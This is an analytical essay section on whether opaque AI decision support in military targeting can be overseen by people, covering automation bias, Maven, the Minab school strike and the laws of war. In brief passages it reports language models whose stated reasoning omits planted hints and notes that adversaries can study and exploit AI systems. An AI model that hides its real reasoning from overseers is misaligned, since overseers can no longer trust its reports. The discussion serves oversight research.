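### Handlers and their dogs

Like Hill and Blair, Wood thinks people can use opaque systems responsibly. But while they value machines that surprise their users, he wants users to know their machine so well that it seldom surprises them, and he compares these users to the handlers of military dogs.

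A good handler cannot read a dog's mind but knows what the dog will probably do and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. If Buddy sniffs because there might be food, a lead is optional, but if he knows there is food, the lead has to go on immediately because the food might be poisonous. Wood could tell a stranger that the second kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might understand better than Wood why dogs behave as they do and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

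This is why Wood thinks explanations matter mainly to engineers. He also worries that they could make users less careful. Officials might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that anyone trained on one system can run a similar one by reading its explanations. He blames the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on poor teamwork between people and machines, and thinks a more explainable system would not have prevented it. The adviser's unchecked readout fits this view, although a clearer display might have helped.

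Wood writes mostly about autonomous weapons, but his idea also applies to decision support. An officer who has used a river-crossing program in thirty exercises may have noticed that it underestimates the difficulty of soft ground after rain. When it recommends the Marsh, the officer can send engineers to test the soil without knowing which internal numbers cause the error.

Wood points out that nobody can say in advance what a drone will do in an unexplored tunnel, because nobody knows what is in there. It is more useful to know how the drone reacts to particular things it might find. In the same way, a staff could know when its software is reliable and still be surprised by what it recommends. Wood does not ask users to predict every recommendation, and users who could do so would not need the software.

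### An enemy who adapts

Handlers learn by repetition, and war may differ from training. Simpson accepts that a commander would have practised with a system many times before using it. But the system's value depends on how well it predicts the enemy, and nobody trains against the real enemy. Once fighting starts, each side changes its methods in response to the other, so the commander has to keep asking whether the system's record in training still applies.

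A dog handler also has some advantages that a staff does not. The handler can usually see that a situation is new, because there is a fire or a panicking crowd, but a staff may not notice that the enemy has replaced half the guns on a ridge with dummies. The handler also works with the same dog from one day to the next. When the language model in Maven changed, any feel that users had developed for the old one may not have applied to the new one.

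The enemy can study the machine too. Shin knew KataGo's answers because anyone can download the program and practise against it. An enemy who captured a planning system, or guessed which commercial model it used, could do the same. Falco's record does not show whether a machine can withstand such study. Its developers had trained it against 102 AI opponents to make it robust, and they had fixed a tendency to fly below the minimum altitude, which Banger tried to exploit in the last fight. But Banger had only five fights, lasting about ten minutes in all, while a real enemy would have months.

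Armies could prepare by having a red team, a group of officers who play the enemy, spend months looking for ways to fool the system. Users would then learn how it behaves when someone is trying to mislead it. The red team will not think of everything, so trust based on these tests will be strongest where the enemy can change least, as in routing supply convoys far behind the front. It will be weakest for campaign plans, where Hill and Blair expect AI's originality to matter most.

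## How hidden reasoning affects human checking of targets

Hill and Blair want machines to do most of the checking, but for now a person has to approve a target. Witnesses told Congress in September that this may not be enough to keep people in control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Approval works as a check only if the person is able to find a mistake, has time to look for one and still makes the effort.

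### How approval becomes routine

Suppose that in 2016 an analyst looked at a satellite image of an enemy base and recorded one building as a barracks, with 95% confidence. In 2026 a program proposes that building as a target.

The problem starts when the program combines the old record with newer signs of activity, such as radio traffic from the base, and reduces them to a nomination with a name, coordinates and a score. If 3% of such buildings change use each year, only about 74% of the barracks of 2016 are still barracks, so the 95% should have fallen to about 70%. A program with no rule for ageing records will keep using 95%. The radio traffic may raise the score further, even if all of it comes from the building next door.

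The officer who reviews the nomination sees the score but not the source or its date. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One, in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, that text written with language models loses the signals readers use to tell who wrote it. A summary written this way may also hide from the officer whether the analyst was hesitant or confident.

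Officers also have little time to check each target. At the Iran war's average of 340 targets a day, five officers who each spent eight hours a day only checking targets would have seven minutes per target. At the first day's rate of 1,000, they would have less than two and a half. Feldstein told O'Connor that the real windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

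Finally, approval becomes a habit. If 98% of nominations are sound, an officer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. Each of the five officers would handle 68 targets a day, of which one or two would be bad. Unless somebody reports back on what the missile hit, the officer never learns which ones, and after months of this comes to see checking as wasted effort.

An opaque model makes the second stage worse because an officer who asks for the reasons cannot get them. But a program with ten readable rules could fail in the same way if none of them mentioned the date of the record.

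### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies first met this problem in air defence, which *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) calls the closest comparison to AI in targeting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

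A British board of inquiry investigated the first case. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world rather than the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring unit. They thought they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

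These criteria were rules that an engineer could have read and tightened. But the crew had only a label to go on and a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had taught operators to trust the software.

That trust made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots also made two fatal mistakes by engaging friendly aircraft. That is only roughly one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but it is 18% of the 11 targets the Patriots engaged. A crew that sees the label "missile" needs to know how rare real missiles are compared with friendly aircraft, which depends on the war and not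 on the software's reasoning.

### People who follow bad advice

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security, because automation bias can lead people to follow the machine even against the evidence. In some tasks, the person should not intervene at all. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can.

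Kahn and Michael Horowitz tested automation bias in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received suggestions from an AI or a human analyst, described as more or less competent. Kahn and Horowitz measured whether participants switched their answers to match the suggestions.

People's reliance on the AI varied with their knowledge of the technology. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If an army gives a new system to tens of thousands of people after a short course, the course might therefore move them from suspicion to overconfidence. However, the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.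 The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at risk if they misidentified an aircraft.

Two studies from 2026 used chatbots. At the Wharton business school, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants in the first experiment scored about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and telling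 them how they had done did not eliminate the effect.

Shaw and Nave call this reliance on AI "cognitive surrender". Defense One describes users as relying on the AI even when they know it is wrong. The experiments support a weaker claim, because the researchers hid the errors. Participants could have found the errors with a minute of arithmetic, but many did not check.

The second study, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths at Princeton, tested whether a chatbot helps people discover that they are wrong. Its 557 participants saw a set of numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and tried to work out the rule behind it by looking at more examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the rule the person already had in mind, which made people more confident in their guess but brought them no closer to the real rule. People who saw examples picked at random from all those that fitted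 the real rule found it about five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

If an officer asks a language model whether a building is a barracks, the model might list the guard post, the perimeter wall and the parked lorries as evidence, even though a school beside a base could have all three.

### When explanations help

Explanations have both increased and reduced this kind of over-reliance. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People accepted the AI's answers more often when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

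Explanations did reduce over-reliance on AI in some of the experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023. Their 731 participants had to find the way out of mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, participants over-relied on the AI less when its explanation made the answer quick to check. When following the explanation took as much work as solving the maze, they had no reason to use it.

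Most of the disagreement between the studies is probably due to whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. A paragraph of reasons for a legal puzzle gives people something to agree with, but they still have to solve the puzzle to know if the paragraph is right. A useful explanation for a target would make the target easier to check. A recent photograph of the building, shown beside the photograph the analyst used in 2016, would do this better than a fluent account of why the building is a barracks.

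Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 participants. It reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. An army that chose its software based on users' preferences could easily pick a version that does less to reduce over-reliance.

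None of these experiments used officers choosing real targets, though their mixed results match those of DARPA's Explainable AI programme.

### Civilian harm in Maven's early years

The longest record of AI in American targeting comes from Maven, but it is hard to interpret. Shabibi (2026) investigated the programme's first years in *Maven's dawn*, published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. He dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

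One of his cases comes from the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in Syria in 2019. Most of the surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

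If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A detection does not show what the driver intends. Jatho and Kroll's warning about the word "recognition" applies here. Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, because without it nobody would have noticed the vehicle. Even a perfectly clear explanation of how the software found the vehicle would not have helped the commander, who needed to know who was inside.

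Shabibi compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. He concludes that harm increased and that there is no evidence AI reduced it. The second conclusion is safer because nobody outside the government can compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, since the number that used it is classified.

At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes the US military announced rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. If one civilian had died for every five strikes in both years, deaths would have risen from seven to about 13 without any change in accuracy. Maven could also have caused part of the increase in strikes by finding more targets. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, under the same rules.

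The Intercept's headline about the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gives the order of events accurately, but readers may take it as a claim about cause, which goes further than the analysis does. Supporters of Maven also need evidence that the software made strikes more precise, and Shabibi found none.

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times quoted, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then. Even if a system identified every building and vehicle correctly, it could still fail to determine whether the people inside were soldiers.

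### The school in Minab

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 am local time on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International (2026) quotes the provincial governor as saying that a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, an hour later. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. She cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which shows that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016.

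Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182:

- O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission's figures imply at least the same number, since it counted at least 178 dead in two strikes and 22 of them died elsewhere.
- Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.
- Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, gave at least 165 in March, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* at least 175.
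- A report carried by the broadcaster KEYT attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media, which makes 182.

Part of this spread may come from sources reporting the same number differently. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* also cites Iranian state media but gives 168 as the total number of dead. In every count, most of the dead were children.

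It is well established that the missile was American. An early US assessment reached that conclusion within two weeks, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the New York Times' report that the assessment blamed outdated targeting data. Trump had at first blamed Iran. Airwars records that by June the US government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base.

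At the end of November the Pentagon had still not released the full investigation. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to the report on KEYT, and an official attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and involved several layers of missteps. In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). O'Connor summarises media reports, based on US officials, that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

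The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not strayed from the base next door. It criticized the attackers for aiming at the building without properly verifying what it was, which it called reckless and "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, says that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, which is easy to misread as a claim that the attackers knew it was a school. The mission's findings are compatible with American officials' description of the strike as accidental, if whoever chose the target believed the building was still part of the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

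### Maven's part in the strike

The Maven Smart System supported the opening bombardment, and Minab was among the places hit that day. It is much less clear whether the system played any part in the choice of this building.

There are at least three possibilities. Maven's models might have proposed the building as a new target. The building might have been on a list that people drew up years earlier, which Maven stored, ranked and passed on. Or Maven might have been part of the checking, and people might have relied on it to catch errors it did not check for. "Over-reliance on AI" could describe any of these, and only the unreleased review is likely to show which happened.

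General Caine described long planning for the opening strikes, which makes it more likely that the building was on an old list. An official's remark that the failures went back years also suggests that several reviews missed an old entry. If so, the software would mainly have passed along a human mistake quickly and made it look current.

The language model's role is even less certain. Summers writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in the war. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists, and that it had no way of knowing how the military was using the model. This is a good reason for concern about using Claude for targeting, but it is not evidence that Claude had anything to do with the school.

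### Old data, missing staff and speed

Stale data is the best-supported explanation. If the record described the building as part of the base, it had been wrong since the wall went up, at least nine years before the strike. A human planner with a paper file could have made the same mistake. NATO planners did in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases they used to check for protected buildings did not show the embassy at its current address.

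Verification is supposed to catch such errors, but staff cuts may have weakened it. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work fell from 10 people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year.

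A larger team could plausibly have noticed the school, since looking for schools near targets was the kind of work it did. But no public evidence shows that anyone would have assigned this target to one of the missing staff. The responsible-AI office was also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 posts by the month the war began. The office deals with policy, so its vacancies are less directly connected to any single strike.

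Whether speed contributed is harder to judge. A former senior military official told Defense One that about two weeks into any conflict, forces finish their prepared list and begin demanding new targets. The missile hit the school one hour into the war, so that demand cannot explain the strike. If planners had listed the building months earlier, they had plenty of time to look at a new photograph. Speed could still have mattered if commanders wanted so many targets for the first day that nobody could recheck them all. It might also explain why warnings were ignored, if they arrived late, but their timing is not public.

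Opaque reasoning is the explanation with the least evidence. There is no published account of a model's unexplained judgement causing the school to be targeted. The age of the information does seem to have been hidden, at least from whoever gave the final approval. An army can fix that without understanding a neural network, because a date is easy to store and display.

### Whether human terms would have exposed the error

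A program that reasoned exactly like a good planner might have written that the building stands inside a naval base, that the base belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, and that the building is therefore a military target. Each step is easy to follow, but the first is false, and an officer could discover this only by checking evidence outside the explanation. Bansal's experiments suggest that such an explanation could have made the officer more willing to approve the target.

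A better kind of human-like design might have helped at Minab. Like the Navy's TADMUS aid, it might have listed its assumptions, such as "the building is still part of the base" and "nobody has built a wall since the last image". Such a list shows officers what to check. But on the first day of a war, the same two assumptions might appear beside several hundred other targets, and officers could learn to skip them.

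The likely effect of different remedies depends on whether they bring in new information. The table assumes that the record was old and that nobody had compared it with the site as it was in 2026:

| Remedy | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|
| Readable reasoning based on the old record | Probably not |
| A second program that uses the same record | No |
| A list of assumptions, or the date of the record | Yes, if somebody followed it up |
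| More time to approve | Only if somebody used it to get newer evidence |
| A check against recent images | Probably, even if the program doing it was opaque |

An opaque program that had learned to spot playgrounds could have flagged the building without an explanation, and an analyst could then have checked the picture. Congruence with human reasoning matters more when looking at a picture is not enough, as when the captain had to work out what two Iranian pilots intended.

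Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new checks could be an improvement if they use recent images and alert a person when those images conflict with the database. If they mainly reprocess existing intelligence, they will repeat its mistakes, and officers may approve targets more readily because an AI has already "verified" them.

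The Pentagon is also moving to restore as many as half of the posts it cut across the department, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), which cites The Atlantic. Additional staff would help settle conflicts between a database and a new image.

They could also study afterwards what went wrong. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike, because a military that does not assess the results cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon has made that assessment harder. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its civilian-protection work.

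## Whether law and responsibility require reasoning a person can follow

The UN mission faulted the attackers at Minab for not verifying what the building was, a duty they would have had whether or not they used software. Diplomats agreed the main rules on attacks in 1977, and none of them covers how a machine should reason. Whether commanders may act on reasoning that nobody can follow therefore depends on what the rules require of the commanders themselves.

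### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which has more than 170 member states. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the core duties also exist as customary law, which binds every state:

- Distinction (Article 48): forces must tell civilians from fighters and civilian buildings from military ones, and attack only what is military.
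- Proportionality (Article 51): they must not attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions (Article 57): they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target.

Good results alone do not satisfy any of these duties. A commander who fires at an unknown building and happens to hit a barracks has still broken the law, because Article 51 also forbids attacks that are not aimed at a specific military target. A commander who attacks a school may have committed no crime if he checked properly and had good grounds to think it was a barracks. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected from the information available.

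Proportionality depends most on reasons. In the earlier rocket example, striking the ammunition depot instead of more launchers spared the port 18 rockets in a week. Suppose there are houses near the depot, and a program estimates that the strike would kill six civilians. The commander has to decide whether six deaths are excessive in relation to that advantage. If the program returned only the word "proportionate", the commander would have neither figure and could not justify the attack to anyone. If it returned the estimate of six deaths, the commander could weigh it without knowing how the program calculated it, as long as tests had shown that such estimates are usually close.

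The law requires a commander to have reasons for an attack, but they need not be the program's reasons. A recent photograph of tanks in a yard is a good reason even if opaque software picked out the yard. The requirement is harder to meet when the commander has only the program's output. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, ask whether relying on probabilities weakens duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack. A program that correctly identifies 95% of a country's buildings may do much worse in a district where families have moved into empty barracks.

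The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025, the ICRC says that users must not make AI output the sole basis for a legal assessment, and must check it against all other information reasonably available. This would rule out acting on an AI recommendation alone, whether its reasoning is opaque or perfectly clear.

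### Whether weapons review covers advice

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Decision support software is not a weapon, so whether Article 36 covers it depends on whether it is a "means of warfare". Lawyers usually define that term as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack.

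Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that targeting software meets this definition even though people make the final decisions. His examples are three Israeli systems used in Gaza: Gospel, which suggests buildings to strike; Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks those people to their homes. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. By this test, a program that recommends where to cross a river would probably not need review unless it also chose which enemy guns to hit first.

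States have not settled whether legal reviews of weapons must cover decision support. The ICRC wants reviews to cover any decision support that is part of the process of using a weapon. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. It does so as a matter of policy, and says that Article 36 is not customary law. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile system should consider a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of it. This approach is harder to apply to a platform like Maven, which supports many weapons but is not part of any of them.

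The Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Israel have both joined, may also require legal reviews. Their first article obliges states to ensure respect for the law of war, and the ICRC thinks this includes a duty to conduct reviews. Buchan agrees, but thinks the duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 and applies only just before a state puts a system into use. Enforcement would be difficult either way, since states usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct them.

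Reviewers must decide how far good test results can make up for a missing explanation. Buchan warns that if a program distinguishes civilians from fighters very accurately in tests but nobody can explain why, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". "Luck" seems too strong for a program that has passed thousands of fair and varied tests, but those tests are evidence only about similar conditions. Buchan notes that an enemy could alter a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. He thinks reviewers may have to forbid a system, or restrict it to stable environments or defensive uses, unless technical experts can show that it is explainable, predictable and secure.

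Reviews can also go out of date. Buchan thinks a system counts as new after any material change, and the ICRC wants a fresh review whenever a change alters how a system works. The change of language model in Maven seems to be such a change, because different models produce different advice on the same crisis.

### The argument about blame

Even if a recommendation passes every legal test, it may leave nobody properly responsible for a death. The argument runs as follows:

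1. People are to blame for a wrongful death only if they knew the relevant facts, or could and should have found them out.
2. If a recommendation is opaque, the commander does not know why the program made it and has no way to find out.
3. So if a hidden flaw leads to a wrongful death, either nobody is to blame or the commander is blamed for something that nobody could have known.
4. Neither outcome is acceptable when a state kills people.

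Blanchard and Bruun add the problem of "many hands". Designers, data suppliers, buyers and users all affect what a system does, so it may be hard to identify whose decision caused a particular error.

It is widely accepted that an individual's blame depends on what they knew, but a state can be liable without such knowledge. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may owe compensation. It can therefore be responsible for a death even if no individual is to blame.

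A commander who does not know why a program chose a building may still be able to find out what the building is, and whether the attack is lawful depends only on that knowledge. But sometimes there is no separate way to identify a target. If software marks a man as a militant because of a pattern in his phone records, no photograph can confirm that he belongs to an armed group. If the software cannot show the pattern either, an analyst may have nothing to check.

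One reply is that relying on an untested system is itself blameworthy. A driver who never has the brakes checked cannot know that they will fail on a particular bend, but is still to blame for the crash. Suppose tests show that a program is wrong about one target in 20. A commander who approves 100 of its targets without further checks does not know which are wrong, but should expect about five to be. If nobody has tested the program, the commander cannot even estimate how many are wrong, and is to blame for approving them anyway.

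This reply is strong against a commander who chose the system, but weaker against a junior officer whose superiors installed it and expect a decision every seven minutes. In that case, most of the blame belongs to the people who bought the system or set the pace, and investigators need records of who they were. These may matter more for accountability than an explanation of the model.

The reply also does not cover a system that people tested thoroughly and used sensibly, but that failed anyway. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, just as nobody may be to blame when a well-maintained missile malfunctions. There are too few comparable cases to test campaign plans thoroughly, so the reply implies that commanders should not act on an opaque plan without independent grounds for thinking it will work. Hill and Blair would probably find this too restrictive.

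Another version of the argument does not depend on blame. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer writing on the ICRC's blog, thinks respect for humanity requires that someone can accept responsibility for a decision to take a life, and can know and express the reasons for it. A commander who can say only that the program is usually right and that it picked this man has given a reason to trust the program, but no fact about the man. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* goes further and argues that we cannot claim a decision as our own if the reasoning behind it is not. This seems too strong, because a general who adopts a staff officer's plan has still made a decision, usually without repeating the officer's calculations.

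### Human minds are opaque too

A general cannot directly observe a staff officer's reasoning either, and Kovite (2019) argues in *I, Black Box* that people greatly overrate their ability to explain their own decisions. In one experiment she describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. None of them mentioned the words as a reason, and they said instead, for example, that they liked the box. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women and then had to explain their choice, but the researcher sometimes gave them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 25% of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

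The detergent experiment resembles the tests in which researchers plant hints for language models. Kovite, a military lawyer in the US Army reserve, hoped that explainable AI would report its reasoning more accurately than people do. Language models have not clearly done so, since in Young's tests their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only about 70% of cases.

Kovite's military examples show how much damage human reasoning can do. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan saw girls cutting grass with sickles and took them for men building a fighting position, one of them with a weapon on his back. Their commander authorised an air attack. The soldiers had come under attack in the area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this made them more likely to see a threat.

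In 2015 an American gunship struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, killing about 40 civilians. Before it fired, one of the crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians and was told that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning. But a program could make much the same mistake if it treated everyone in a building as hostile because an old database entry listed the building as hostile.

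Commanders have at least three reasons to trust subordinates that may not apply to machines, so it may be fair to demand more of software even if people are this unreliable.

Commanders can question human advisers about their reasons, which is useful even when people misreport what led to their decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was false. He explained that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He also had "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably decided the matter. But his superiors could judge whether his stated reasons were good without knowing whether he had acted on them. A language model can also give reasons that others can judge. The real cause of the advice matters more when a commander wants to know whether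 to trust the adviser next time, and a model's stated reasons are poor evidence of that cause.

Commanders and subordinates also share training. An officer knows roughly what a colleague will notice and would never do, while software can fail in ways that no officer would expect. Wood argues that long practice with one system can make it more predictable. A shared background can also lead people to make the same mistake. The soldiers who mistook the girls for fighters had all been through the same week of attacks.

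Finally, subordinates can be punished. A soldier who invents a report risks prison, which gives him a reason to be careful that a program doesn't have. In practice, armies are often lenient. The US military, for example, disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz strike but brought no criminal charges. Still, an army that wants to trust software as it trusts officers has to make somebody liable for the software's mistakes, such as the official who approved it or the company that supplied it.

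### Whether AI could judge better than leaders do

The human record also supports the more ambitious claim that AI could improve decisions to use force. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that proponents expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. The ICRC accepts that carefully used tools could help, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protective emblems.

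Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers the decision to go to war. The just war tradition holds that leaders should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic grants that people are bad at judging this, since leaders throughout history have overestimated their chances and have fought out of revenge, fear and frustration. In 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A program does not act from revenge or fear, and it might estimate the odds better.

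Somebody has to define success first. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Renic doubts that a program can learn much from past wars when success meant something different in each. Programs can also count tanks more easily than measure morale or the will to fight. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory was never in doubt, and Renic thinks software would have confirmed this, but the country then collapsed politically.

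People made both of these mistakes without AI, so the examples show that a badly chosen goal can ruin a decision, whoever does the calculation, but not that the forecasts would be useless. Before intervening in Libya, planners could have asked a program how likely the state was to collapse within three years of a victory. Renic fears that leaders given a precise probability of victory will stop asking such questions. This is plausible, given how people defer to machines, but the article's evidence is historical and doesn't include tests of leaders using AI.

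If Renic is right, leaders most need to understand the program's criteria for success. These criteria are much simpler than its calculations, and even an otherwise opaque program can display them.

### What the ICRC and states want

The ICRC wants more transparency than the law clearly requires. Its submission says developers should design decision support so that users can challenge the output and understand how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight the system gives its data, and how current the data is. Knowing how current the data was would have been relevant at Minab. The ICRC also wants armies to slow down deliberately at some points in planning, and to suspend a system when reviews of past operations reveal a problem.

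The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what the weapons do. It does not propose a similar ban on opaque decision support, although it would keep all such software out of nuclear command and control. Treating the two differently makes sense if a person has the time and evidence to check the software's advice, but otherwise the advice is little different from an autonomous weapon's decision.

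Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until several conditions are met, including predictability, explainability and traceability in all systems. If "explainability" means faithful explanations, this condition would probably exclude current language models.

States have agreed on much less. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that people must be able to foresee and control the effects of weapons, but in June 2025 there was no international forum dedicated to decision support. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, one recommendation was that governments document decisions so that accountability for automated weapons remains traceable. According to Ermert's *Artificial Intelligence: Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* (2026), only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the recommendations. The recommendation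 on documentation concerned only records of who decided what, which a government could keep without being able to explain a model.

### American policy and the people who carry it out

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. According to the Department of War, the 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive covers weapons, so it is unclear whether it applies to software that only gives advice. A commander could also exercise judgment over a strike without understanding why a program proposed it.

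The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020. One of these, traceability, calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Good engineering records could largely satisfy this, even if nobody could explain an individual recommendation.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rapid update of the directive. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says the order gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth with concerns that the revision could shorten testing and limit human judgement. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met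 its September deadline.

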